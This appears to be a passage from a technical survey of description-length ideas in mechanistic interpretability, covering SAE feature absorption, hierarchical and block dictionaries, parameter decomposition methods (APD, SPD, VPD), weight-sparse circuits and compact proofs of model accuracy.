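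Chanin and colleagues then looked for absorption in Gemma Scope, Google DeepMind's open collection of SAEs trained on its Gemma 2 language models. In one SAE, feature 6510 seems to detect words that start with "S", with an F1 score of 0.81. (F1 combines the share of a detector's detections that are correct with the share of real cases it finds, and 1 is perfect.) But it doesn't fire on the word "short", where feature 1085, which responds to variants of "short", fires instead. Feature 1085 is only about a fifth as aligned with the "starts with S" direction as feature 6510, but it fires about five times as strongly, so it contributes a similar amount of that direction. Switching off feature 1085 strongly reduced the model's tendency to name "S" as the first letter. After they removed the feature's "starts with S" component, switching it off no longer had a significant effect.

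Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of open-source ones, and changing the size or sparsity did not eliminate it. Somebody who relies on feature 6510 will miss "short" without warning. The researchers worry more about features meant to track bias or deceptive behaviour, where such a gap could matter a great deal.

Replacing L0 with a sum of entropies doesn't remove the incentive for absorption, since both measures fall when the animal feature stops firing on birds. A hierarchical code makes the unabsorbed pair shorter to describe than the absorbed pair, but only by 0.0024 bits, or less than half a percent. For rare features, the difference is approximately 1.44 × p₁ × p₂ bits, where p₁ and p₂ are the frequencies of the two mutually exclusive features in the absorbed pair. If each fires on one token in a thousand, the difference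 is less than two millionths of a bit.

The hierarchical code's small lead was calculated for features that are either on or off. If every active feature also needs a 7-bit coefficient, as in the GPT-2 example, a bird token takes two coefficients under the hierarchical code and one under absorption. The extra coefficient adds 0.02 × 7 = 0.14 bits per token on average, nearly sixty times the lead. The hierarchical code can then be shorter only if the second coefficient is easy to predict from the first, or if it reduces the reconstruction error enough to justify the extra bits.

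### An ideal code for all features together

All three schemes distinguish the same three situations: no animal, a bird, or some other animal. A sender could ignore the features and assign a codeword to each situation. If the situations have probabilities of 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08, the ideal code takes 0.541 bits on average, whichever of the three dictionaries the sender started from.

Any relabelling of the features that can be undone without loss leaves the length of the ideal joint code unchanged, because the situations and their probabilities stay the same. In the splitting example, the joint code takes 0.938 bits if A and B are independent and 0.680 if they coincide on 8% of tokens, whether the dictionary has two features or three. The length would be the same even for features that scrambled the situations beyond recognition, as long as the scrambling could be reversed. These lengths leave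 out the bits for the dictionary itself. Compression alone therefore gives no reason to prefer one of these dictionaries, and any preference comes from restricting the sender to a weaker code.

Some restriction on the code is unavoidable, because a joint code for 25,000 on-off features would need a probability for each of 2^25,000 combinations, too many for anyone to estimate or read. Coding each feature separately also resembles the way researchers work. They usually open a page about one feature, look at the inputs that activate it and write a label, without considering the other 24,999.

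Separate encoding can select features that are difficult to understand separately. An animal feature that doesn't fire on birds still satisfies independent additivity in the decoder. A researcher who sees it fire on dogs, cats and horses will label it "animal", and will be wrong about every bird. To label it correctly, the researcher has to know about the bird feature too. People also understand hierarchies easily, and somebody who reads "sparrow" doesn't need to be told separately that the text is about an animal. A hierarchical code seems to model such a reader better than separate codes do, although neither Ayonrinde and colleagues nor Chanin and colleagues tested this on people.

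Ayonrinde and colleagues allow hierarchies under a looser version of additivity. Features may form trees in which a child feature can fire only if its parent does, and a person then has to understand each tree as a unit. They expect useful trees to be shallow and to connect closely related features.

### Dictionaries with a built-in hierarchy

*Tree SAE* (Cao, Nhat and colleagues, 2026) trains an SAE with this structure, setting a child's coefficient to zero unless its parent is active. Training periodically moves children that have stopped firing to parents that are very active or leave large errors. On one layer of GPT-2, with about 24,000 features, Tree SAEs had less absorption and splitting than a standard SAE and did about as well as Matryoshka SAEs, whose first few features must already give a usable reconstruction. Automated interpretability ratings were similar. The rigid structure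 also left many features that never fired.

These results suggest that a hierarchy can reduce absorption, but Cao and colleagues also show why a conditional code isn't enough to find a meaningful hierarchy. One of their parent features fires mainly on expressions of time, such as "today" and "morning". Three other features fire only when it does. Two fire on particular kinds of time expressions, but the third fires on political words such as "Republican" and "Democrat", where the supposed parent is only weakly active. Another feature fires on 20% of all tokens and has no discernible meaning, yet most of the less frequent interpretable features fire only when it does.

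A conditional code would save bits on all of these pairs. A child that fires on one token in a thousand, always together with a parent that fires on 20% of tokens, takes 0.0114 bits per token on its own and 0.0091 given the parent, a saving of a fifth even though the parent means nothing. Cao and colleagues therefore add a second condition. They train a linear probe, a simple classifier that reads the activations, to find the direction that best identifies the child's concept, and require both the parent's and the child's directions to align with it. A bit count can't replace this condition because it uses only firing frequencies, which contain no information about directions. Some pairs in their trained trees still violate the alignment condition.

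### Two explanations from the same dictionary

Choosing a dictionary doesn't always settle the explanation of a particular activation. Ayonrinde gives a simple example. Suppose that a dictionary contains the directions d₁, d₂ and d₃ = d₂ − αd₁, for some number α. Then

1 × d₁ + 1 × d₂ = (1 + α) × d₁ + 1 × d₃

Both sides rebuild the same activation with two active features, so they have the same L0 and the same error. Yet a reader would look up the labels of features 1 and 2 in one case and of features 1 and 3 in the other. Although the reader might reach the same conclusion either way if the labels were perfect, a large α can make the two explanations very different when they are imperfect. The encoder outputs only one of the explanations, but Ayonrinde doesn't think this makes it the right one, because another encoder trained for the same decoder might output the other.

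He found an approximate case in a Gemma Scope SAE with α = 0.01. According to the automatically generated labels, one explanation was entirely about symbols and the other was about expressing inability. But d₂ and d₃ are almost the same direction when α is this small, so the example is mainly evidence that the labelling procedure can give very different labels to nearly identical directions.

Ayonrinde's remedy is to choose the explanation that takes fewer bits. If α = 3, the coefficient of feature 1 is 1 in the first explanation and 4 in the second. If 4 is a much rarer value than 1 for this feature, it has a longer codeword, so the first explanation takes fewer bits unless feature 2 takes many more bits to encode than feature 3. Choosing the smaller sum of coefficients would give the same result here, but Ayonrinde sees no principled reason to prefer that sum to some other measure of size.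 The sum would also add a third criterion to error and sparsity, whereas description length replaces sparsity.

This usually breaks the tie, but the result depends on the encoder. Finding out which coefficients are rare requires running an encoder on a dataset and counting, and a different encoder may give different frequencies. In the Gemma case, the coefficients 1 and 1.01 would take almost the same number of bits, so the choice would depend mostly on how common the other two features and their values are, which doesn't show which label is correct.

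### Features with several dimensions

An SAE's code also assumes that each concept corresponds to a single direction. InceptionV1, an older image model, has neurons that detect curves, each for a narrow range of orientations. The features of SAEs trained on the model divide up the orientations in much the same way. In *Structuring Sparsity*, Fel and colleagues instead treat such a family as one feature with several dimensions, dividing the dictionary into G blocks of b directions each. Each block is on or off as a whole, and the sender transmits b coordinates for each block that is on. These coordinates form a vector whose length shows how strongly the concept is present and whose direction shows which version of it. On InceptionV1, a single block responded to curves of all orientations.

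The idea that such grouping shortens a description is older. In *Learning with Structured Sparsity*, Huang, Zhang and Metaxas (2009) measured the complexity of a sparse signal by the bits needed to say which of its p entries are nonzero. If these entries fill g of m known groups, each of size k₀, naming the groups takes g × log₂(2m) bits, while naming the entries one by one takes at least g × k₀ × log₂ p. The strict version of this scheme keeps the code short by giving single entries an infinite code length, so it can't encode a signal that doesn't consist of whole groups.

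Fel and colleagues write the description length of an activation as a sum of four terms:

L(x) = log₂ C(G, k) + L(z) + L(r) + L(D)/N

C(G, k) is the number of ways to choose k active blocks out of G, so the first term is the code length for specifying which blocks are active (the support). The second is the code length for their coordinates. The third is the code length for the residual, the part of the activation that the blocks don't explain, up to the tolerated distortion. The fourth is the code length for the dictionary, spread over N tokens. Ayonrinde and colleagues had left out the last two terms.

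Choosing 16 blocks out of 8,192 takes 164 bits. If each block has four directions, the dictionary has 32,768 directions, of which 64 are active. An ordinary SAE with the same numbers of total and active directions would need 664 bits to identify the active ones, because any 64 directions could be active together. With blocks, one label identifies four directions, but the sender must transmit all four coordinates even if only two are needed to represent the concept.

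The shorter label also changes what a person has to understand. Rotating a block's directions and coordinates together leaves the reconstruction unchanged, so the individual coordinates have no meaning of their own. To see what a block represents, Fel and colleagues find the main directions in which its contributions vary and use them to colour patches of images. Independent additivity now applies to blocks, and a reader has to understand each block as a whole.

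### Measuring the blocks

Fel and colleagues first tested three versions of the method on synthetic data. They placed 128 factors in a 128-dimensional space, half of them single directions and half curved shapes such as circles, spheres and spirals, and added up four factors at a time. They then measured how much of each factor's variance one matching block could reconstruct. The three versions scored between 0.93 and 0.97, close to the 0.99 they got with the true subspaces, while an SAE scored about 0.53. Blocks can therefore recover such factors when they exist, but the test doesn't show that real networks contain them, because Fel and colleagues built the data from the kind of sum that the method assumes.

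For DINOv3, Fel and colleagues chose the distortion by making the activations gradually coarser and checking when simple classifiers began to fail. Image classification and segmentation hardly suffered until about 20% of the variance was lost, but depth estimation kept 95% of its accuracy only up to a loss of about 10%. At a distortion of 20%, the version with perpendicular directions within each block had its shortest descriptions at two to four dimensions per block, with fewer dimensions in wider dictionaries. Results at 10% were similar. A version without the perpendicularity constraint did best with one to three dimensions, so in some settings the ordinary SAE, with one dimension per block, was best. Fel and colleagues describe the minima as shallow and the grid of tested sizes as coarse, and they trust the direction of the effect more than any particular number.

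Only the support term is an exact count, and it treats all sets of k blocks as equally likely. Nobody transmitted the other parts. Fel and colleagues estimated the code and the residual from variances, using a formula for normally distributed data. A coordinate with variance σ² contributes

½ log₂(1 + σ²/δ)

bits whenever its block is active, where δ is the tolerated squared error. Real distributions may need fewer bits. For instance, a single angle fixes a point on a circle, but the formula charges for two coordinates. It may therefore overestimate the length by different amounts for different block sizes, which matters if the minima are shallow.

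The comparison with SAEs is also uneven, because Fel and colleagues varied b while keeping G and k fixed. An SAE with G directions was therefore compared with a block dictionary that had b times as many. The support term was the same at every block size, so the 500-bit saving in the example above does not affect the location of the minimum, which depends mainly on the balance between a smaller residual and more coordinates. Matching the number of directions would add the saving on labels to the blocks' advantage, but would also let the SAE reduce its residual. Fel and colleagues note that the blocks' advantage in reconstruction shrinks in wider dictionaries, where several small blocks can cover one concept.

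They also measured how many dimensions the blocks used. The stable rank, which compares a block's variation in all directions with its variation in the strongest one, levelled off near three on average, even in blocks with 16 dimensions. They conclude that DINOv3's features are roughly three-dimensional, but their figures for effective rank, a measure that gives more weight to weak directions, make this less clear. At b = 16, the effective rank was about ten (about 60 to 66% of the available dimensions) for two of the three versions and just under three (about 17%) for the third.

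To test whether blocks match recognisable concepts, Fel and colleagues looked for the single block that best detected each class in ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Blocks achieved higher F1 scores than SAE features at every sparsity, and the gap grew with block size. Some of the gap may come from extra fitting, because the procedure used the class labels to fit the best direction within each block, whereas an SAE feature has only one direction. A test with computer-generated scenes gave stronger evidence. As a virtual sun moved around twelve objects, one block tracked the amount of sunlight on all of them and another tracked the shadows.

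Fel and colleagues suspect that blocks would be the wrong choice for language or video. They expect concepts that are hierarchical, overlapping or spread out over time to need features of a different shape, and so a different code.

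## Description length of weights and circuits

Blocks and trees change the shape of a feature, but they still describe activations, which are the results of a network's computation. A researcher can have short dictionaries for two consecutive layers without knowing how the features in the first produce those in the second, which depends on the connections between them. Two dictionaries of 25,000 features each have 625 million possible connections, and doubling both dictionaries quadruples that number. Yet the step between the layers may be a single 768 × 768 matrix, which has fewer than 600,000 weights however many features the researcher chooses.

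Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, make a similar argument. Training a dictionary doesn't encourage sparse connections to the next dictionary, and feature splitting adds connections even if the layer does something very simple. They therefore try to compress the network's weights. Their method, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), looks for groups of weights that the network uses together. Listing the weights neuron by neuron would be perfectly accurate, but the list would be long and the neurons would still be polysemantic.

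### Weights as a sum of components

APD treats all N weights of a network as one long vector θ and writes it as a sum:

θ ≈ P₁ + P₂ + … + P_C

Each component P_c also has N entries, so it can extend over many neurons and several layers. Braun and colleagues give the example of a network that has stored the fact "the sky is blue". The weights that store it may be spread across layers, but they form a single direction in the space of all possible weights. Changing the weights along this direction changes the output on inputs that call for the fact, but a researcher should be able to delete the component without affecting the output on any other input.

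The ideal decomposition has the shortest description of the components used on each input. In the simplest case, every component is a rank-one matrix, which reads one direction of the incoming activation and writes one direction of the outgoing one. Naming an active component takes log₂ C bits and saying how much it matters takes another α bits, as with the index and coefficient of an SAE feature. A component of higher rank needs only one name but α bits for each rank, so the description length for an input x is

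L(x) = sum over active components of (log₂ C + α × rank of P_c)

where the rank is added up over all layers.

The value of α determines what counts as one component. Suppose that C = 1,024, so a name takes 10 bits, and that α = 5. Two rank-one components that are both active take 30 bits separately and 20 if merged. When only one of them is needed, the merged component still takes 20 bits, while the single one takes 15. If both are equally common, merging shortens the average description when each is active on more than half of the inputs that activate the other. With α = 45, the threshold is 90%. At α = 0 everything merges into one component, the original network, and as α grows without limit every component has rank one. Braun and colleagues therefore call α a setting for the resolution of the decomposition, and no fact about the network determines its value.

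A receiver needs the coefficients in an SAE code to rebuild an activation, but these bits only identify which components to look at. A receiver who has the input and all the components can add up the components and run the network without any further message. L(x) is therefore better understood as the amount of machinery a reader has to study for one input than as the number of bits needed to transmit the network's behaviour. It also leaves out the bits for the components themselves.

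### What training optimises instead

Neither the number of active components nor their rank changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient-based training can't minimise L(x) directly. APD substitutes three losses that it can minimise:

- **Faithfulness** is the squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the components.
- **Minimality** replaces the count of active components. APD estimates how much each component affects the output, keeps the k components with the largest estimates, and trains them to reproduce the output without the others. In practice it fixes the average k over a batch of inputs.
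- **Simplicity** replaces the rank. The rank of a matrix is the number of its singular values that aren't zero. APD adds up the singular values of the active components, each raised to a power p below 1.

Training minimises a weighted sum of the three. There is no fixed tolerance for error, so the weights decide how much inaccuracy a shorter description may buy. (By contrast, Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues (2026), in *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability*, propose minimising complexity above a set level of faithfulness.)

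Each substitute introduces its own errors. The minimality step uses gradient attributions, which estimate the effect of deleting a component by extrapolating from the slope of the output at the current weights. If part of the network is saturated, that slope can be close to zero even though deleting the component would change the output a lot. The simplicity loss, unlike the rank, falls when all singular values shrink by a tenth, so it favors components that are slightly too small. Someone also has to choose k, which for a real network requires knowing in advance how many mechanisms an input uses.

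### Random deletions instead of attributions

APD also needs a lot of memory, since every component is as large as the whole network. *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) replaced most of the procedure. Its method, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one pieces called subcomponents. For a 768 × 768 matrix, a subcomponent takes 1,536 numbers instead of 589,824. A matrix can have more subcomponents than it has rows or columns.

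SPD then trains small auxiliary networks to predict a causal importance g between 0 and 1 for every subcomponent on every input. During training, it multiplies each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1 and requires the output to stay the same. A subcomponent with g = 1 always stays intact, while one with g = 0 may be anywhere between intact and deleted. A penalty on g keeps the auxiliary networks from setting g to 1 for every subcomponent.

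SPD removes k, the gradient attributions, the simplicity loss, and the part of the ideal loss that determines when to merge rank-one pieces into components. It minimises roughly the number of pieces in use, and the researcher has to group them into components afterwards.

### Toy networks with known mechanisms

Both teams tested their methods on small networks whose mechanisms they thought they knew. The simplest is a toy model of superposition, which compresses five inputs into two numbers and then reconstructs them. This works because few inputs are active at a time. When only the third input is active, only the third column of the weight matrix matters, so the mechanisms should be the five columns. Singular value decomposition, the standard way to factor a matrix, can find at most two components here.

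A harder network computes x + ReLU(x) for each of 100 inputs, where ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. It has only 50 neurons, so the functions have to share them. Other versions spread the neurons over two or three layers. In the table, "direction" is the average cosine similarity between the recovered and true columns, and "length" is the ratio of their lengths. Both are 1 in a perfect decomposition.

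| Toy network | Result with APD | Result with SPD |
|---|---|---|
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions | direction 0.998, length 0.893 | direction 1.000, length 0.993 |
| 40 inputs in 10 dimensions | direction 0.996, length 0.935 | direction 1.000, length 1.010 |
| 5 inputs in 2 dimensions, with an added identity matrix | failed | all five columns, and two pieces for the identity matrix |
| 100 functions, 50 neurons, one layer | one component per function, some with traces of a second | one piece per function in the input matrix, one block for the output matrix |
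| The same over two layers | similar, but more components with two functions | similar to one layer |
| 102 functions, 51 neurons, three layers | struggled | similar to one layer |

APD's components are 7 to 11% too short in the first two rows, as expected from a loss that rewards shrinking. SPD has no such loss, and its components hardly shrink. In the third row, which tests feature splitting, SPD used two of its 20 available subcomponents for an identity matrix of rank two.

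Braun and colleagues also checked the 100-function network by deleting half of the components at random. The error rose only slightly if they spared the components for the active inputs, but sharply if they deleted those components. The result depended on k. At k = 1.28, the value they chose, some functions were spread over several components. At k = 1, which matches the average number of active inputs, more components learned two functions in full, because some batches had more active inputs than components to handle them.

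In another experiment, Braun and colleagues wrote the network by hand, so the correct decomposition is known. The network approximates four trigonometric functions with ten neurons each. APD found the decomposition approximately, with some weights in the wrong component, but only in a run that they picked from many. Small changes in the settings changed the results greatly. They suspect that hand-written networks are harder to decompose than trained ones. SPD was less fragile, although its results in the two- and three-layer networks still depended on the random starting point.

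The two methods also disagree about the output matrix of the 100-function network. APD divided it into about 100 components, one per function. SPD found 50 pieces that are always active together and so form a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues originally considered both answers possible, but now believe APD was wrong because of a badly chosen k. Yet SPD also divides the matrix into roughly one piece per function if the penalty on importance is too strong. The high reconstruction errors in that case are a reason to distrust the result. Still, the correct answer for this matrix comes partly from the method under test, so only the input matrix provides an independent check.

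### A lookup table with a perfect score

Suppose a researcher invents one low-rank component for every input in the training data, each giving the right output for its input on its own. The researcher then adds a final component equal to the original weights minus all the others, and declares it inactive on every input. The components add up exactly to the network's weights, each input uses only one of them, and the output is always correct. Yet they explain nothing about how the network works, because constructing them required only its outputs.

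Braun and colleagues describe a similar counterexample that uses specialised networks instead of single inputs. The ideal description length wouldn't rule out the lookup table because, as with the dictionary that copies its data, it doesn't count the bits for the entries. The final component adds nothing to the length because it is never active.

APD's developers exclude such solutions with a stricter definition of "inactive": deleting any combination of inactive components, fully or partly, must leave the output unchanged. In the lookup table, leaving half of the final component in place would ruin the output. Two components that cancel each other out also count as active, because deleting only one of them changes the output.

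Nobody can test every combination of deletions, so APD relies on its attributions instead, while SPD samples combinations at random. Random samples are unlikely to include the worst cases, because thousands of inactive pieces are each multiplied by a different random number and many of the resulting errors cancel out. A decomposition can therefore have a low SPD loss even though some combination of supposedly harmless deletions would destroy the network's behaviour.

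### A whole language model

In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) search for these combinations deliberately. Their method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), keeps SPD's random deletions and adds others that an optimiser chooses to do as much damage as possible. They applied it to a four-layer language model with 67 million weights that they had trained on the Pile, a large text collection. Earlier work had applied SPD to a single layer of GPT-2, but not to a whole language model.

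VPD also has a new penalty on frequent use, because rank proved to be a poor measure of simplicity. Several unrelated mechanisms can add up to a single rank-one matrix if the network never uses them at the same time. In one theoretical construction, groups of eight circuits merge this way. The new penalty for a piece that is fully important on n tokens of a batch is n × log₂(1 + n). Splitting a piece that has two unrelated jobs, each on 1,000 tokens, into two separate pieces therefore lowers the total penalty from about 21,900 to about 19,900. The penalty per token rises with frequency of use, whereas an entropy code gives frequent events shorter codewords than rare ones.

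The decomposition covers 24 weight matrices and leaves out the model's embeddings, the tables that translate between tokens and vectors. Of 38,912 subcomponents, 9,972 remained in use, and on average 205 were active per token. Specifying which 205 are active takes about 1,440 bits if all sets of that size are equally likely. Each subcomponent has between 1,536 and 3,840 numbers, depending on the matrix, so together those in use have between 15 and 38 million, compared with 28 million in the original matrices. Any saving comes from how few subcomponents a reader has to consider for one token, since VPD doesn't compress the network's weights.

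Keeping only those pieces makes the predictions worse:

| Subcomponents kept | Prediction loss | Training compute at which the original model had this loss |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 | 82% |
| Inactive ones reduced at random | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

The 205 active pieces alone therefore perform about as well as the original model did after an eighth of its training. Bushnaq and colleagues note that a published SAE with 16 million features recovered 10% when it replaced a single layer of GPT-4, but they say these percentages are hard to compare across models.

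Their main comparison is with transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a layer's output from its input. With each method's usual training objective, VPD lost less accuracy at the same sparsity. When they matched the objectives, VPD no longer did better on every test, but its performance degraded less than the transcoders' when the test differed from the training objective. The methods differed more clearly in feature splitting. As the number of available subcomponents varied from half to four times the original, VPD consistently used 6,500 to 7,000 of them, counting those active at least once in a million tokens. The number of transcoder features in use grew almost in proportion to the size of the dictionary.

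There is also some causal evidence that the pieces correspond to real parts of the computation. Attention layers move information between tokens using several units called heads, which work in parallel, and one behaviour can be spread over many heads. Bushnaq and colleagues found two subcomponents that together make the model attend to recent tokens. Removing their joint contribution eliminated this attention in every head where it had been moderate or strong. The researchers' attempt to edit the model by hand was less convincing. They changed one subcomponent so that the model would complete emoticons with an "o", but a conventional adapter, a small addition to the weights trained on 947 examples, had fewer side effects for the same result. They had also picked emoticons because few subcomponents seemed to be involved.

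The search for harmful deletions remains the hardest test. Bushnaq and colleagues measured how far the predictions moved from the original model's, using the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical predictions. The divergence was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search, 3.84 after 80 steps and 40.2 after 320. Guessing uniformly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give at most 10.8 nats. Partially removing some sets of "unimportant" subcomponents is therefore worse than replacing the model with random guessing.

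Neither a low loss after 20 steps nor a high loss after 320 is enough to tell whether the decomposition is correct. Unused circuits leave a little noise in a network, and an optimiser with enough steps may add up that noise until it changes the output. Demanding complete robustness could then rule out short descriptions that are correct for nearly every practical purpose. Bushnaq and colleagues admit that they have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness is enough, and they suggest testing the deletions that researchers expect to make.

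VPD searches for a short description of the weights used on an input. Bushnaq and colleagues call this a proxy for what they want, a short description of the computation. Two simple subcomponents can interact in a complicated way when their outputs pass through the same neuron, and neither the number of subcomponents nor their rank reflects this. Bushnaq and colleagues' diagrams record how strongly one subcomponent influences another, but not the function that connects them, so nobody could calculate the model's output from a diagram alone.

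### Counting the edges of a circuit

Researchers can also train a network to have few connections from the start, rather than decompose a finished one. Gao and colleagues at OpenAI did this in *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits* (2025), forcing nearly all weights of small language models to be zero. They then looked for the smallest circuit that could do a simple task, such as closing a string in Python code with the right kind of quotation mark. A node in these circuits is a single neuron or a single channel of an activation or attention head. Their pruning procedure learns which nodes to keep and freezes the rest at their average values, keeping as few as it can while the loss on the task stays at a fixed target. The size of the circuit is the number of edges, meaning nonzero weights between the remaining nodes. At a similar general prediction loss, circuits in the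 sparse models were about sixteen times smaller than in dense ones.

The fixed target works like the tolerance ε for dictionaries, and the edge count is a crude description length. To see how crude, take a hypothetical circuit with 100 edges and 40 nodes, in a network with 10 million nonzero weights and 100,000 nodes. Its description could include:

| What the receiver learns | Bits |
|---|---|
| Which 100 of the 10 million weights are in the circuit | 1,801 |
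| The values of these weights, at 8 bits each | 800 |
| Which 40 of the 100,000 nodes are in the circuit | 505 |
| A ten-word label for each node, at 10 bits per word | 4,000 |

A receiver who already has the sparse network needs only the 505 bits for the nodes, because the nodes determine the edges and their values. A receiver without the network needs the edges, their values and the averages of the frozen nodes. The number of edges is 100 for both receivers. It would also be 100 in a network with 10 billion nonzero weights, where specifying the edges takes 2,797 bits instead of 1,801. The comparison between sparse and dense models has the same problem. If the dense models have more nonzero weights, each of their edges takes more bits to specify, so correcting for this would favour the sparse models.

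The labels would take more bits than the rest of the table, and an edge count includes none of them. A 100-edge circuit therefore gets the same score whether each of its neurons detects one recognisable thing or nobody can tell what they detect. Pruning also tests only one combination of deletions, in which all the discarded nodes are frozen at once. If two discarded nodes cancel each other out, the circuit reaches its target loss without them, even though both are active in the full network.

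## Proof length as a measure of explaining behaviour

A proof can cover every set of deletions at once, whereas pruning a circuit tests one set and an adversarial search tests only the sets it finds. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) turn an explanation of a network into a proof that the network answers correctly on at least some share b of its inputs. They judge the explanation by how close b comes to the true accuracy and how much computation is needed to check the proof.

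In the slide deck *Compact Proofs*, team member Gibson (2024) calls this a "compression-based metric" of understanding. Researchers could use such a metric to optimise their explanations or automate the search for them, and the proof would also be a guarantee about the network.

### From an explanation to a proof

Running a network on every input and counting the correct answers proves its accuracy without requiring any understanding of the network. This bound is exact, but the calculation grows with the number of inputs. A lower bound of 0% takes no calculation and is true of every network. Gross and colleagues call such a bound vacuous. A compact proof takes less calculation than running every input and still gives a bound well above 0%.

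Each proof has two parts. One is a program C that takes the network's weights and returns a number. The other is a mathematical argument Q, which shows that this number can't exceed the true accuracy, whatever the weights are:

C(weights) ≤ accuracy

People have to write Q only once for each type of network and task. They then run C on each trained network's weights, and the record of that calculation completes the proof. Any reasonable Q is much shorter than the list of weights, so Gross and colleagues use the length of the calculation alone as the length of the proof.

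The explanation determines how C saves work, but C cannot assume that the explanation is true. If the explanation treats some part of the network as unimportant, C has to allow for the worst effect that part could have. Gross and colleagues compare this to a deletion test that sets the unexplained parts to their most harmful values. A false explanation can therefore make the bound low but not incorrect. The lookup tables that got perfect scores under APD's ideal description length do not help here, because checking one entry per input takes as long as running the network on every input.

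### The largest of four numbers

Gross and colleagues trained 151 small transformers, which differed only in random seed, to read four whole numbers between 0 and 63 and return the largest. Each model had a single attention head and no other layers between its embedding and its output. On average, the models were right on 99.92% of all sequences, although they had trained on less than 2.5% of them.

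The head attends to large numbers and copies what it attends to. From the position of the last number, it takes a weighted average over all four positions. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies its weight by about 3.4, so 52 gets nearly 500 times as much weight as 47. The head then raises the score of each number in proportion to its weight, and the model outputs the number with the highest score. Copying is unreliable for numbers below about seven, but only one sequence in 7,000 consists entirely of such numbers.

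The order of the numbers and the last number also affect the scores slightly. When the researchers removed the effect of order on attention, average accuracy stayed practically the same. The last number also influences the output through a direct path that bypasses the head.

### Replacing enumeration with facts about the weights

The brute-force proof runs all 64⁴ = 16.8 million sequences, which takes about 140 trillion additions and multiplications.

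A shorter proof uses the fact that attention is a weighted average. Ignoring the small effect of order, whether a wrong answer scores higher than the right one depends on a sum with one term for each position. Suppose the sequence is 17, 9, 52, 30. For any wrong answer, either 17 or 9 contributes more to that answer's score relative to the score of 52. Replacing the number that contributes less with a second copy of the one that contributes more can only raise that relative score. So if the model returns 52 for both 17, 17, 52, 30 and 9, 9, 52, 30, it must also return 52 for the original sequence.

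The program therefore only has to check sequences with at most three different numbers: the largest, the last and one other. There are about 87,000 ways to choose these three, with a few cases for each. The program assumes the least favourable order instead of trying them all. Gross and colleagues call this the cubic proof, because the number of operations grows with the cube of the vocabulary size. It takes four million times fewer operations than brute force and proves an average accuracy of at least 95.3%. This is 4.6 percentage points below the model's actual accuracy, because the model gets some sequences right even though it might fail on one of their simplified versions or in the assumed worst order.

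The sub-cubic proofs avoid going through combinations of three numbers by using more information about the trained weights. Attention depends on the size of a number and hardly at all on which number comes last. The program can therefore treat all numbers well below the maximum as one group and use the worst case for how the head copies them. When the second-largest number is too close to the maximum, the program skips this step and counts the sequence as wrong. This can lower the proven accuracy bound considerably, since 6% of all sequences contain a number exactly one below the maximum, and 28% contain one that is one to five below it.

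The direct path from the last number has little effect, so the program computes the most harm this path could do for any last number and uses that value in every case. Some proofs are also shorter because they approximate the table of attention scores, which has an entry for every pair of numbers. The first component of the table's singular value decomposition is about 620 times as large as the second, so these proofs replace the table with the first component and a bound on the error.

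The worst cases of two quantities can contradict each other when each is found separately. Suppose one quantity equals y and another equals −y, where y lies between 0 and 10. Their sum is always 0, but a program that minimises each separately gets 0 − 10 = −10, because it sets y to 0 in the first and to 10 in the second. Gross and colleagues reduce this error by first moving the average effect of y from one quantity to the other, so that the program minimises over that effect only once. This step alone doubles the bound of the basic sub-cubic proof.

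In the table, v = 64 is the number of possible values, k = 4 is the length of a sequence and d = 32 is the width of the network. The bounds are averages over the 151 models.

| Proof | Cost grows with | Operations | Proven accuracy | Unexplained dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Brute force | v^(k+1) × k × d | 2^47 | 99.92% | 2^30 |
| Cubic | v³k² | 2^25 | 95.3% | 2^14 |
| Sub-cubic | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 70.2% | 2^13 |
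| Sub-cubic, without moving averages | v²k² + v²d | 2^21 | 34.9% | 2^13 |
| Sub-cubic, attention table simplified | v²k² + vd² + v²d | 2^22 | 67.5% | 2^12 |
| Sub-cubic, attention table simplified further | v²k² + vd + v²d | 2^21 | 31.6% | 2^12 |

The savings in computation grow with the length of the sequence. For twenty numbers, brute force would take about 2^70 times as much computation as training GPT-3. The cubic proof takes less than two minutes and still proves an accuracy of 88.4%.

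### Unexplained dimensionality

The last column of the table measures how much each proof leaves unexplained. Unexplained dimensionality is the number of free parameters needed to describe the model's behaviour completely, assuming that the structure used in the proof is correct. Gross and colleagues calculate it by adding up the sizes of the parts that the proof treats as black boxes. Brute force treats the whole model as one black box that assigns 64 scores to each of 64⁴ sequences, which makes 2^30, or about a billion, free parameters. The cubic proof splits the model into five tables with 12,800 entries in total, which the paper rounds to 2^14.

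Across 102 proof strategies, Gross and colleagues found that shorter proofs tend to leave fewer dimensions unexplained. They call this "a suggestive correlation". It is limited evidence because 100 of the strategies are variants of the sub-cubic proof and are therefore far from independent. The two quantities also overlap by construction, since a program has to examine the entries of any table whose structure it can't use. Even so, they can move in opposite directions. Simplifying the attention table halves the unexplained dimensions but doubles the number of operations in one of the proofs above, at least after rounding.

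Across all strategies, proofs that use more of the explanation give looser bounds, but among proofs of the same type, a more accurate explanation gives a tighter bound. For example, proofs that reduce the attention table to one component have tighter bounds on models where that component is more dominant. Gross and colleagues explain the pattern across strategies by comparing it to lossy compression, where a shorter description usually loses more. As with rate and distortion, neither proof length nor the bound is enough by itself, and the method has no rule for choosing between a 95% bound that takes 2^25 operations and a 70% bound that takes 2^21.

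### Errors without structure

The attention table is a product of several smaller matrices. Multiplying them out and keeping only the largest component of the result leaves a small error. Simplifying each matrix first would take less computation, but the proof then has to account for how the separate errors combine. Gross and colleagues found that the worst possible combination was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the accuracy bound trivial.

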